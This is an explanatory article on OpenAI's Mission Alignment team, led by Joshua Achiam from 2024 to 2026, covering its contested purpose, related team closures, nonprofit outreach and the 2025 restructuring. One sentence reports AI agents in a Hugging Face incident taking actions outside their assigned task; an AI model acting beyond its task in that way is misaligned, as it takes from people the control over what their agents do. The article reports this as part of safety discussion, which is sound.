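# OpenAI's Mission Alignment team: what it was for and what it did, 2024 to 2026

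## OpenAI's mission and the two meanings of alignment

OpenAI had a small Mission Alignment team from late 2024 to early 2026. Joshua Achiam, who had worked on AI safety at the company since 2017, led it. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news of its closure, the team had seven employees at the end. It published little under its own name, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from OpenAI or Achiam.

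Accounts of the team's purpose differ. OpenAI called it "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission", as quoted in Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, wrote that OpenAI had formed it to keep the company's AI models safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. These are hard to read as two emphases on one job, because explaining a mission takes writers and speakers, while making a model safe takes engineers, experiments and access to models in training. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the word "alignment", which means one thing when applied to a machine and another when applied to a company.

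### The mission and the money

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means, roughly, AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it more commercially, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, OpenAI also promises to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", to do the research that safe AGI requires, and to put its duty to humanity ahead of its other duties. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission in *Our principles* in April 2026, after the team had closed. However, Euronews (2026) found that the new document gave AGI less prominence than the charter had.

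The wording has changed more in the nonprofit's tax returns, where it matters legally because the US tax authority can use it to judge whether the organisation deserves its exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the versions from 2016 to 2024. In the first, OpenAI aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2022 it added the word "safely". In 2024 it cut both phrases and kept only the sentence about AGI and all of humanity. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the loss of "safely" to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business. That may be right, but the short sentence had already appeared in the 2018 charter, where the next sentence is about building "safe and beneficial AGI". Whether safety is part of the mission or one of the promises attached to it therefore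 depends on the document, and anyone responsible for the mission would have had to decide which it was.

A company might want somebody in that job because its investors' interests can conflict with its mission. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to expand its research and products. Investors' returns were initially capped, with profit above 100 times an investor's original investment going to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, left the nonprofit with 26 percent of the business, Microsoft with roughly 27 percent, and staff and other investors with the remaining 47 percent. Shareholders generally gain when a company sells more and sooner, but the charter's promises may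 at some point require OpenAI to sell less, or later.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from critics of the restructuring, argues in legal terms that OpenAI designed nonprofit control so that it could use market forces without letting them overwhelm its charitable purpose, and that removing that control would threaten the purpose. The nonprofit's board still has real powers. Its Safety and Security Committee has a duty only to the mission and, at least on paper, can halt a model's release, as Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in a later update. But a committee of directors rules on a few large questions, and a company can also drift from its mission through many small decisions, such as which customers to take on or what to lobby for.

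OpenAI had also grown quickly. It had 1,700 employees by October 2024, nearly 1,000 more than eleven months earlier, according to *End of an Era*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete. More than half the staff had therefore joined within the past year, about six years after the charter. Someone had to explain to them what the mission meant for their work. That would be reason enough to set up a team like Achiam's, though it does not prove that it was OpenAI's reason.

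### Aligning a model and aligning a company

Technical alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. *Hello World*, the post that introduces OpenAI's alignment research blog, says the researchers want systems that follow human intent even under adversarial conditions, avoid catastrophic behaviour, and stay controllable and "aligned with human values". Panda used almost the same phrase for the Mission Alignment team.

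OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment in *An Alien Mind*. Goal alignment means that an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment means that it holds to general principles, and acts reasonably on them, when its instructions conflict or a situation is unlike those in its training.

The simplest technical failure is a model that ignores an instruction. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, specifically to do as users asked, but OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* says that InstructGPT models sometimes failed to "follow simple instructions". A user might ask for a one-sentence summary and get five sentences. Newer systems can fail in odder ways. Pachocki mentions an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents respected a boundary against manipulating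 people but took other actions outside their task. Researchers fix both kinds of failure by working on the model itself, either changing how they train it or finding better ways to monitor what it does.

Mission alignment means keeping an organisation's conduct in line with its stated mission. It concerns people and their decisions, so better training data will not help. The charter contains an unusually clear test. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If a rival reached this point and OpenAI kept competing under pressure from its investors, it would be acting against its charter. OpenAI might deny this, since someone has to judge whether the rival is safety-conscious and how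 close it is to AGI, and the charter leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements".

Even if every model OpenAI trained during that race were perfectly obedient, and so technically aligned, mission alignment would have failed. Obedience could even make matters worse. If a company sold its best system only to a few powerful buyers, against the charter's promise on concentrated power, those buyers would gain more power the more faithfully the system followed its instructions.

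Conversely, a company could keep every promise in its charter, pay for safety research, share the results and stand ready to give way to a better project, and its models might still ignore instructions because nobody yet knows how to make them reliable. OpenAI's charter commits it to doing safety research but cannot guarantee that the research will succeed. In September 2026, Pachocki judged that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

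The two kinds of alignment overlap at one point, since a company that released a model it knew to be dangerous would fail at both. People who look after a mission like OpenAI's therefore have to care about the state of technical alignment even if they do none of the research. This overlap may be why some reporters confused the two. OpenAI's leaders have sometimes distinguished them. In *Our principles*, for example, Altman describes "technical alignment" as one strand of the company's safety work.

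The term "mission alignment" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's description of a support function covers explaining the mission. Data Phoenix added a stronger task, ensuring that the company's internal operations were consistent with the mission. A team could explain the mission well while the company ignored it, so evidence that Achiam's team explained the mission is not evidence that it checked whether the company followed it.

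### The teams that closed before it

The team's closure made the news even though it had only seven members, partly because OpenAI had already closed two other teams with related concerns, and the departures had drawn public attention.

The Superalignment team, which OpenAI formed in 2023, did technical alignment research. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which was meant to work out in under four years how to make superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) safe. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Leike wrote as he left that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Obsolete reports, based on press accounts, that the team never received the 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power it had been promised.

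Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which did policy research. He defined readiness as being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially, and he said his advice was for executives and the board. He resigned in October 2024, writing that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He did not think OpenAI's leadership would dispute this. The company broke up his team at the same time. The team's economists moved to a new chief economist, its other members joined various teams, and Achiam took over some of its projects.

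So when OpenAI closed a team with "alignment" in its name in early 2026, many readers could see it as part of a familiar pattern. Panda called it the second time that OpenAI had disbanded "a core safety-focused unit", and Data Phoenix called it the second "mission-focused" team that OpenAI had closed. Both counted Superalignment as the first and left out AGI Readiness, which was arguably closer to Mission Alignment. AGI Readiness also dealt with the company's conduct and society's preparations, and some of its work went directly to the Mission Alignment team. Such grouping continued in August 2026, when OpenAI also broke up its Preparedness team and CTech named the AGI readiness and mission alignment teams among that team's predecessors.

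### Joshua Achiam before September 2024

Achiam's career gave people another reason to expect a technical team. He took degrees in physics and aerospace engineering at the University of Florida, then worked on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, at the University of California, Berkeley. He joined OpenAI as an intern in mid-2017 and became a full-time research scientist, working mainly on safety.

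His doctoral thesis, Achiam (2021), *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addresses the problem that a system has to try new actions to learn, but in some settings certain errors are unacceptable even once. To address this, Achiam modified the optimisation problem that the system solves. This is technical safety work, close to technical alignment and very different from explaining a company's mission to its staff.

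Achiam also wrote Spinning Up in Deep RL, a free educational resource on deep reinforcement learning, which combines trial-and-error learning with large neural networks. His *Stuff I've Done* lists it first among his teaching materials, along with a workshop of the same name that he led at OpenAI in 2019.

Achiam later testified in the lawsuit between Altman and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, that Musk had once called him a jackass in front of colleagues during a heated argument about AI safety. Several of the colleagues thanked him afterwards, including Dario Amodei, who now heads the rival company Anthropic. Achiam also received a golden donkey trophy with an inscription urging him to keep being a jackass for safety. *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (Qin, 2026), a Chinese report on his later resignation, retells the story. The episode took place years before the team existed and concerns only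 Achiam, but it suggests that some colleagues valued him for speaking up.

By his own account, his interests had shifted before he took the new post. In a talk that OpenAI (2026) published in February 2026, he said he had started on the technical side of safety and gradually concluded that some questions about what is safe have no algorithmic answer and have to be settled through "negotiation with society as a whole about what counts as acceptable risk". By 2024, his technical publications no longer gave an accurate picture of his interests.

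He left OpenAI in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described his exit as one of a series of departures from the company's "safety and alignment teams".

### Timeline, September 2024 to February 2026

- 25 September 2024: Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, announces that she is leaving, and so do two senior researchers. The same day Altman names Achiam Head of Mission Alignment.
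- 26 September 2024: Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI is preparing a new structure in which the nonprofit's board would no longer control the for-profit arm.
- October 2024: OpenAI disbands the AGI Readiness team. In his farewell message Brundage refers to the Mission Alignment team that Achiam "is building", so a month after the appointment the team was still taking shape.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI announces its restructuring. The for-profit arm becomes a public benefit corporation, a company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control after all.
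- Early 2026: OpenAI disbands the Mission Alignment team and moves its members to other teams.
- 11 February 2026: Achiam, in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, announces his new role, in which he will study how AI is going to change the world. One colleague joins him, the physicist Jason Pruet.

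## How OpenAI and the team's head defined its job

OpenAI does not seem to have published a founding announcement or a list of duties for the Mission Alignment team. The available evidence of its job is a sentence by Altman, a biographical note on a company website, a few minutes of a talk by Achiam and scattered information about its staff. Any account of the job therefore depends heavily on small differences in wording, probably more than the writers intended.

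### Altman's sentence

Altman gave the first description of the team's job in a note to employees on 25 September 2024, which he also shared on social media, after Murati had announced that she was leaving. In the note he announced the exits of two research leaders, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, and new roles for six other people, according to O'Brien (2024), in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*.

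Achiam was one of the six. As Head of Mission Alignment, he would report to Altman and work across the company to "get all pieces (and culture) right", so that OpenAI would be "in a place to succeed at the mission". The note included no other details about the job, such as a team, a research agenda, a budget, or the power to stop or change other people's work at the company.

The other appointments in Altman's note were easier to understand. Mark Chen would lead research with Pachocki, and Matt Knight would be chief information security officer, a job that many companies have. "Head of Mission Alignment" was not a standard title, and "all pieces" could cover hiring, lobbying, product launches or the company's legal structure. Altman presumably did not mean Achiam to run part of research, since he had just put Chen and Pachocki in charge of it.

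Culture was the only part of the team's job that Altman singled out. A month later, as he left OpenAI, Brundage argued in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that culture matters especially at a company building the most advanced AI, because regulation leaves so many decisions to the people who work there. If Brundage was right, shaping OpenAI's culture could affect what the company did in all the cases that no law covers. Altman may have meant something similar, or he may have meant morale, which had just suffered.

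Business Today's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reacts after longtime CTO Mira Murati steps down* paraphrased Achiam's task as making sure that OpenAI "remains true to its broader goals", a job that sometimes requires objecting to what the company does. Altman had written "succeed at", which is closer to a manager's job. OpenAI's leaders believe that they have to build AGI, and pay for building it, in order to spread its benefits, so someone whose task is to help the mission succeed might reasonably spend a year helping the company to grow. The two tasks can conflict, for example over whether to launch a profitable product early, and Altman didn't say in that sentence which should take priority.

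Elsewhere in the note, Altman wrote that he had spent most of the past year or so on the non-technical parts of OpenAI and was looking forward to spending most of his time on the technical and product parts. He may have wanted Achiam to take over some of his non-technical work. This is only a guess, since Altman did not link Achiam's appointment to his own change of focus, but it would explain why a new post for mission and culture appeared in a note about research executives.

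The circumstances also count somewhat against reading the role as technical. The Superalignment team had closed in May amid public criticism from Leike, and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had left for Anthropic in August. If Altman had been setting up a new technical safety research group, he would have had good reason to say so that day. Instead, he announced a post concerned with the mission and culture. This is not conclusive, since his main task was to reassure people about Murati's exit.

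### From a role to a team

Platformer later wrote that Altman had announced Achiam as leader of a "new team" on 25 September. Altman had written only of "a new role". Platformer's reading is reasonable, since a head usually has people to lead, but there is no direct evidence that the team was formed on that date.

The earliest first-hand sign of a team is Brundage's farewell message of October, in which he mentions projects passing to Achiam. It is unknown whether Altman had planned a team from the start or Achiam asked for one after taking the post. The team may also have been needed to take over unfinished work from AGI Readiness after its break-up.

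Brundage did not name the projects, but he divided the subject into OpenAI's own readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI and the world's readiness, which included the regulation of companies like OpenAI. He had already told the executives and the board a good deal about the gaps in OpenAI's readiness, and he thought he could work on the world's readiness more effectively from outside. When he left, OpenAI lost its most senior adviser on both. Altman's sentence is entirely about preparing OpenAI itself, whereas most of what Achiam later described concerns the world's readiness.

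The title confused outsiders from the beginning. Soon after the appointment, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, described Achiam as OpenAI's head of alignment. He apologised a week later in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, explaining that the real title was "mission alignment" and that the two jobs were "very different", though he did not explain what Achiam's job was. Achiam looked at a draft of the article and confirmed that it had no major errors. He was not endorsing every sentence, but he would surely have noticed a mistake about his own title in the opening lines. It is fair to conclude that in autumn 2024 he did not regard himself as the head of technical alignment.

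### The Forum profile

The next statement is a short biography of Achiam on the website of the OpenAI Forum, the company's events programme for outside experts. It accompanied his online appearance with Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, on 30 October 2025, two days after OpenAI announced its restructuring. OpenAI's *Virtual Event* describes Achiam as the Head of Mission Alignment, "supporting the organization in defining and evangelizing the mission". OpenAI (2025) posted a recording the next day with the same biography.

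"Evangelizing" is the plainest word in these statements. Technology companies have long employed "evangelists" to win people over to a product, and Achiam was to win them over to a purpose. His audience could be staff, the public or both. The event was an example of this communication work, because OpenAI held it to explain to Forum members what the restructuring meant and why the company had done it.

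"Defining" is more interesting, because whoever defines a mission has some influence over what counts as breaking it. Someone with authority to define OpenAI's mission could have decided, for instance, whether it includes safety. But Achiam was only "supporting the organization" in defining it. It is unclear whether he drafted official wording, advised the people who did, or explained in talks what the existing words meant. Nothing in the biography suggests he had a say in the tax return that dropped "safely".

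Altman had used a stronger verb. He said Achiam was to "ensure" that the company got things right, which would make Achiam answerable for much more than supporting others in defining and promoting a mission. The biography described his role as support more than three months before OpenAI's spokesperson called the team "a support function" when it closed. That makes it less likely that the company shrank its description of the job after the fact to make the closure look harmless.

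The biography also says that Achiam "has worked on" AI safety research and operations, research into AI's impacts, and educational resources. The biography's tenses suggest that safety research is part of his past at OpenAI and the mission is his current job. Achiam makes the same distinction on his personal website, *Just Josh*.

The pages that carry this biography amount to a single statement, written by an unnamed person in October 2025 or earlier, so its repetition adds little evidence. OpenAI reused it for a talk in February 2026 under a heading that gave his new title of chief futurist, so the page introduced him as holding both jobs. Another OpenAI event page has the same contradiction, so evidently nobody was revising the text.

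### Achiam's account of his time as head

Achiam himself gave the fullest account, in a Forum talk after the team had closed. The transcript appears in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), posted on 26 February. He said he had served as head because he "was thinking a lot" about how the technology could help OpenAI fulfil its mission. He said he had focused on what AI might do to international security, how philanthropies could make better use of AI to help people, and what new kinds of risk might fall outside present safety frameworks, the rules by which AI companies decide which dangers to test for and what precautions to take.

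All three concern the world outside OpenAI. Achiam did not mention culture or explaining the mission to employees. Altman described work on the company, whereas Achiam described work mostly on the technology and what society does with it. Achiam also said "I" throughout and, as in the announcement of his new role two weeks earlier, did not mention a team. The transcript is rough (it has "opening eyes" for "OpenAI" and misspells a colleague's name), but the "I" recurs too often to be a likely transcription error.

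Achiam said he moved away from technical research because he had changed his mind about where the difficulty lay. In his view, a safe device is not enough if the society that uses it ends up with outcomes its members reject. People first have to tell one another which outcomes they can and cannot accept, then turn the answers into specifications everyone agrees on, and only then can anyone build those specifications into the technology. The last step is, more or less, technical alignment. Achiam was interested in the earlier steps, which he called the "bigger picture stuff".

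He had held views like these for years. Mowshowitz collected posts in which Achiam complained, in December 2022, that almost nobody in alignment research wanted to write a specification, and in July 2023 that many researchers did not seem to know which human values they were trying to protect. Achiam asked how they could expect to give an AI human values without studying those values. Mowshowitz disagreed about the order of work, arguing that people can find out whether they are able to make an AI reflect the values they choose before they decide on those values. On that view, talks about acceptable risk can wait until the technical problem is solved. Achiam's position implies that technical researchers who skip those talks do not know what they are trying to achieve, and that a non-technical role like his was itself safety work. The posts all predate his appointment and none is about the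 job, but they help explain why a safety researcher would have wanted it.

Achiam gave no example in the talk of a risk that present frameworks don't cover, but one of his older posts may show what he had in mind. In it, people ask a helpful, aligned AGI to solve a scientific problem, and the solution allows them to build a superweapon. The AI does what they intended at every step, so better technical alignment would not have prevented the disaster. Company frameworks cover some dangers of this type, such as help with biological weapons, and presumably he was looking for ones they had missed.

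His list should be treated with some caution because he had just become chief futurist and gave it in his first public appearance in that role. A chief futurist would study international security and unfamiliar risks, so he had some incentive to remember the old job as preparation for the new one. Independent evidence supports what he said about security. The newsletter in which Achiam announced the change on 11 February also introduced a paper on AI and international security that he had written with colleagues. OpenAI presented the paper as work from his new role, but he can hardly have started and finished it in the few days since taking up the post.

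At the Forum, he came closest to describing Altman's original task when the host asked him what a good week looked like. He said, in part, that people at OpenAI constantly face complicated questions about how their technology will show up in the world, and that he liked to join those conversations and argue for the public interest. He was describing his work in general and did not tie the answer to either job. He also did not claim that anyone had to consult him.

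When asked how AGI would differ from current systems, Achiam gave his view and then told the audience that they should really ask OpenAI's research team, whose members were "the real authorities" and did the hard work from day to day. He evidently saw himself as outside the group that builds the models, although the question was about capabilities and he was not talking about alignment research in particular.

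### Job advertisements and staff profiles

No advertisement for a job on the Mission Alignment team has come to light. A job advertisement can be better evidence of what a team does than an executive's speech, because a company that misdescribes a job will attract the wrong applicants. OpenAI may have filled the team from inside or through personal contacts, which would be easy with seven people.

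OpenAI did advertise for its separate Alignment team, in a listing titled *Researcher, Alignment*. The job is for people who can turn a vague question about a model's behaviour into an experiment, run it and decide what the results support. They would design evaluations, test how robust models are in different situations, and train models to judge accurately how likely they are to be right. They should have a doctorate or equivalent experience in a field such as computer science, and strong engineering skills with large machine-learning systems. The advertised salary is $295,000 to $500,000, plus equity. The listing does not mention Mission Alignment.

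The advertisement shows how OpenAI describes a technical mandate. It names methods, experiments and models at length. Altman and Achiam never wrote about Mission Alignment in that way. The advertisement also caused some of the later confusion, because *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, TechCrunch's report on the closure, quoted it.

Besides Achiam, only two likely members of the team are publicly documented in much detail. One is Jason Pruet, the physicist who later joined him in the chief futurist's office. According to biographies that circulate online, Pruet was at OpenAI from 2025 and worked on the Mission Alignment team, contributing to "scientific, philanthropic, and national security initiatives". The biographies read like promotional copy, and one wrongly calls his doctoral supervisor a Nobel laureate, but his earlier career makes the description plausible. At Los Alamos, the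 American nuclear weapons laboratory, he led a computing programme that helps to keep the stockpile reliable without test explosions, then became founding director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office. Philanthropy and security are also two of the three topics that Achiam named. If the biographies are accurate, those topics were part of the team's work, not only Achiam's private interests.

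The other is Bianca Martin. Her page on The Org, a website that compiles company organisation charts, lists her position as "Mission Alignment". She has worked at OpenAI since January 2019 on special projects, programme management and product launches, including GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. She also led ChatGPT's international expansion and holds a master's degree in practical ethics from Oxford. The page wrongly places the launch of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, at another company, Vicarious AI. It also doesn't assign her to a team, so "Mission Alignment" may only be a job title she once entered.

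If both belonged to the team, Achiam had at least one colleague who knew national security and large-scale computing and another who knew how to run a launch. They could write about AI's effects on the world, deal with outside organisations and get things done inside the company. They were less obviously suited to running alignment experiments, although Pruet probably knew enough mathematics. No similar detail is known about most of the other members, and if two or three of them were researchers, the team would look better suited to such experiments.

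### Comparing the statements

Altman, Achiam and the writer of the Forum biography agree on very little about the job beyond the mission. Only Altman mentioned culture and work across the company, and only the biography mentions defining and promoting the mission. Achiam named the three research topics, which Pruet's biographies partly support. Brundage, who was leaving, was the only person at OpenAI describing the job before the closure who wrote of a team.

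Some of this disagreement is to be expected because the three sources date from different times. Altman wrote his sentence before any work had begun, so it is evidence of what he wanted, or of what he wanted staff to think he wanted. The biography dates from some point while the team existed. Achiam gave his talk after the work was finished, so it is the best evidence of the three about how he spent his time and the worst about what Altman originally asked him to do.

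Over time, the statements shift from fixing the company to promoting its mission to studying the world. Perhaps the job changed. Achiam may have found that he could do little about the culture of a company growing so fast, or that the outside questions interested him more. He may also have done the internal work all along without mentioning it, since a public event hosted by his employer is a poor place to discuss arguments with colleagues, so his silence about culture is weak evidence that he neglected it. Or "all pieces (and culture)" may never have been a plan, only a phrase written on a bad day to accompany a new title. The statements alone don't show which explanation is right.

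None of these descriptions includes training or testing AI models among the team's tasks. Altman's "all pieces" is broad enough to cover that work, but it could cover almost anything, and he had put other people in charge of research. Achiam's interest in new kinds of risk could have led to new tests, though he spoke of thinking about such risks, not measuring them.

The one real uncertainty is whether the projects that Achiam's team inherited from AGI Readiness gave it some part in testing. Brundage's teams had started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to expose its weaknesses, and had driven the first several system cards, the reports on a model's risks and test results that OpenAI publishes alongside it. But Brundage listed both among past achievements. The work he described as current was a framework for describing levels of AI progress, a conceptual project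 that would have suited a team concerned with what OpenAI's mission means.

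## Work with nonprofits, foundations and the public

Among Achiam's colleagues, Natalie Cone, who manages the OpenAI Forum's community, gave the most specific public account of the Mission Alignment team's work. On 30 October 2025 she hosted an online event at which Achiam and Jason Kwon explained OpenAI's restructuring. According to the transcript (OpenAI, 2025), she said Achiam's team had been working with philanthropists and had recently held "a sort of jam or convening" with university faculty. She then thanked the Forum's members for advising OpenAI and evaluating its models, and told them that "Josh's team leads a lot of this work".

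Cone probably meant that last remark loosely. She was switching quickly between the team and the audience, and "this work" could just as well mean the meetings as the testing of models. Taken literally, the remark would put the team in charge of some testing by outside experts, a more technical task than any in the official descriptions of its job. No other evidence connects the team with evaluating models.

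She was also a host being kind to a guest. Later in the event she said she and Achiam had been getting to know each other over the previous few weeks, and she had only just learned that he started at OpenAI as a research scientist. Her account is therefore fairly good evidence of what the team was doing in October 2025, but poor evidence of what it did the year before.

### Philanthropies and university faculty

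When Cone asked how the OpenAI Foundation would operate, Achiam said "we" were talking to several philanthropies that had large sums to spend. The talks covered where the philanthropies saw chances to do good on a large scale and how AI tools could help. He did not name any of them or mention a grant or a joint project. "We" may have meant the whole company, but the team probably did talk to foundations, since Cone credited these contacts to it and Achiam later listed philanthropies' use of AI among the subjects he had worked on as its head. What the talks led to before the team closed is unknown.

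On 17 June 2026, four months after the team closed, OpenAI held an invitation-only meeting in San Francisco. The agenda in OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* lists Achiam, by then chief futurist, as the opening speaker, on "capability overhang", the gap between what AI systems can already do and what institutions get out of them. The other speakers included Adam Goff of Renaissance Philanthropy, which sets up philanthropic funds, and the directors of two American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Participants were to choose ambitious problems that AI might help to solve, then work out what computing power, data and funding each would need. Pruet (2026) wrote the company's account of the day, *What We Learned at the OpenAI Forum*. The meeting does not count as the team's work, but it brought together philanthropy and national security, two of the subjects Achiam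 had pursued as head of the team, and he and Pruet were both still involved.

The faculty meeting is harder to identify, but Cone most likely meant the first gathering of the Forum's Higher Education Guild, on 20 October 2025, ten days before she spoke. OpenAI invited professors and university leaders to spend an afternoon showing one another how they used AI in teaching and research, and working through exercises on problems such as students' use of ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). The speakers came from institutions including Cambridge, Columbia, Berkeley and Miami Dade College, and Brown University sent its chief investment officer, Jane Dietze.

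The date fits, and Cone was one of the speakers. However, Achiam, Pruet and Bianca Martin were not on the programme. The seven speakers from OpenAI included people from global affairs, the chief economist's office and the group that sells to universities, and none had mission alignment in their title. OpenAI had also held a faculty roundtable in New York that June, so such meetings were not new. The team may have helped organise the October meeting without appearing at it, or Cone may have meant a different meeting.

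The Guild meeting mainly produced recordings. In a session that OpenAI (2025) posted in December, speakers described how Brown was redesigning assignments on the assumption that students would use AI, while keeping some in-class tests without it. Their account might well help another university, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about Achiam's team.

### The Nonprofit Jam and the People-First AI Fund

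A reader of the Forum event transcript could easily mistake two larger projects for the team's work. Achiam referred to "the 1,000 Nonprofit Jam that we ran in many cities", and when an audience member asked whether OpenAI would work with small organisations, he pointed to the People-First AI Fund. Cone also called the faculty meeting a "jam", which adds to the confusion.

The Nonprofit Jam was a one-day training event on 17 July 2025. OpenAI (2025) counted 996 leaders from 695 organisations at ten sites, from Brooklyn to Salinas in California. Volunteers helped them use ChatGPT on their own tasks, most often grant applications and fundraising, and leave with something that worked. Decoded Futures, a partner organisation, supplied a "cookbook" of ready-made prompts. Cone said that schoolteachers in the Forum later adopted the cookbook too, because many of its uses suited their work.

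In a survey after the event, 87 percent of participants called it very helpful or excellent, and 78 percent said they had left with a working process. The most common request was for more time. These are good results for a day's training, but OpenAI ran the survey, gave no response rate and asked about people's intentions rather than what they were doing months later. There is at least one concrete success. Quan Huynh, who runs the Southern California branch of a charity for people with criminal records, built a chatbot that played a donor, and he said that practising with it had helped him secure a $50,000 commitment from a large financial institution.

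OpenAI (2025) credited the Jam to others, announcing that the OpenAI Academy, its training programme, was hosting it with the Walton Family Foundation and Emerson Collective. The executive it quoted was Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Heartland Forward (2025), a partner in Arkansas, also wrote that the Academy was leading the event.

Achiam evidently had some contact with the Jam. He told the Forum what he had heard from participants. One was using AI to research fishing regulations in a place where people depended on overfished waters, though Achiam said his memory of this example was "a little bit fuzzy". More than 100 OpenAI employees volunteered at the Jam, so members of the seven-person team could have taken part without running it, and there is no direct evidence that they did more.

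The People-First AI Fund has an even weaker connection to the team. It grew out of the Nonprofit Commission, a group of outside advisers that OpenAI convened in April 2025 to recommend how its philanthropy should work. The commission heard from more than 500 nonprofits and community experts and published its report in the same week as the Jam. The next day, OpenAI's *A $50 million fund to build with communities* announced an initial $50 million for nonprofit and community organisations, in areas such as education and healthcare. The announcement named no team and listed only "OpenAI" as its author.

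Grants followed within five months. In December, Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that 208 organisations would receive an average of about $195,000 each. The amount and the kind of recipient fit the fund, so these were probably its first awards. At the Forum, Achiam warmly thanked the commission's members for helping OpenAI think about the Foundation's future, which suggests that he followed their work. But nobody has said that he or his team designed the fund or chose the recipients.

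### Explaining the restructuring

Achiam's role at the Forum event was to explain how the new corporate structure served the mission, although OpenAI had promised an explanation from Kwon in the invitation and listed Achiam only among the speakers. At the end, one of the two men said they had done "a couple of things internally" together, so they may have given similar talks to staff.

Achiam used the phrase "mission alignment" several times that day, always about how OpenAI governs itself, not how AI models behave. He said one of the main things "for mission alignment" was that the nonprofit would continue to govern the business.

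Under the new structure, the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in the announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, that the Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion. They make up 26 percent of the company, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. The Foundation also committed an initial $25 billion to health, including open datasets and money for scientists, and to "AI resilience". By this Taylor meant protections for society against AI's risks, comparable to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet.

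The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, whatever its share of the stock, under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI as a condition of not opposing the deal. Accounts of the deal sometimes confuse this control with ownership. Fortune (2026) wrote in February that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control", when it had given up any claim to 74 percent of the shares.

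Achiam said he was most excited that the Foundation could now do good "much sooner". Under the old structure, it would have waited a long time for large sums, because most of its claim was on profits above the cap on investors' returns, and OpenAI was far from making such profits. Now it had its wealth at the start, and its charitable work could develop alongside the technology. He added that the Foundation was already bigger than the largest other nonprofits, which had endowments of around $100 billion.

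This argument has some force, but the $130 billion was in shares, not cash, and OpenAI set no timetable for the $25 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the Foundation had pledged to give away $1 billion over the next year. By September its stake had grown to nearly $200 billion, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that the pledge was less than 1 percent of that, while a private foundation would have to spend 5 percent. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March and still had no chief executive. Even so, $1 billion in a year is probably far more than it could have spent under the old arrangement. Achiam had not promised speed either. He told the Forum that "we don't know exactly how it's going to operate yet".

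He also argued that OpenAI had to replace the old structure because it did not work well. OpenAI had designed it with "beautiful sentiment and idealism", he said, but it turned out "creakier" than anyone expected, as one compromise after another caused problems later. Kwon said that technology investors will accept the risk that a product fails but dislike legal risk and unfamiliar structures, and that every round of fundraising had become harder. Investors are already familiar with public benefit corporations, he said.

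Achiam compared the change to a move along the Pareto frontier (the transcript has "burrito frontier"), an economics term for the set of arrangements in which nobody can improve one thing without giving up some of another. He said the new structure was "at least equivalently good" for the mission and much easier to work with. The comparison slightly undercuts his case, because a move along the frontier always means giving something up, and Achiam did not name anything OpenAI gave up. If the new structure was as good for the mission and better in every other respect, the old one was not on the frontier.

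His last practical point was that easier fundraising would pay for more computing power. He said the safety teams often told him they wished they could run more experiments. More computing power would surely help them, but it would also help the researchers who make models more capable. Safety research gains relative to that work only if the company gives it a large enough share of the computing power, which the Superalignment team reportedly never got.

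### The committee that may weigh only the mission

Achiam's case that the mission still came first rested mostly on the Safety and Security Committee. His argument was roughly that the nonprofit still governs the business, and that the committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board, decides which models OpenAI releases and what safety standards they have to meet. He said the governance documents give the committee's members "the ability" to consider only the mission when they make those decisions, so they are free to ignore the cost to investors.

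Kwon explained the legal mechanism. Directors have a fiduciary duty to act in the interests of the organisation they serve, which for a nonprofit means furthering its purpose. Because the committee belongs to the nonprofit, its members must decide safety questions according to whether AGI will benefit humanity.

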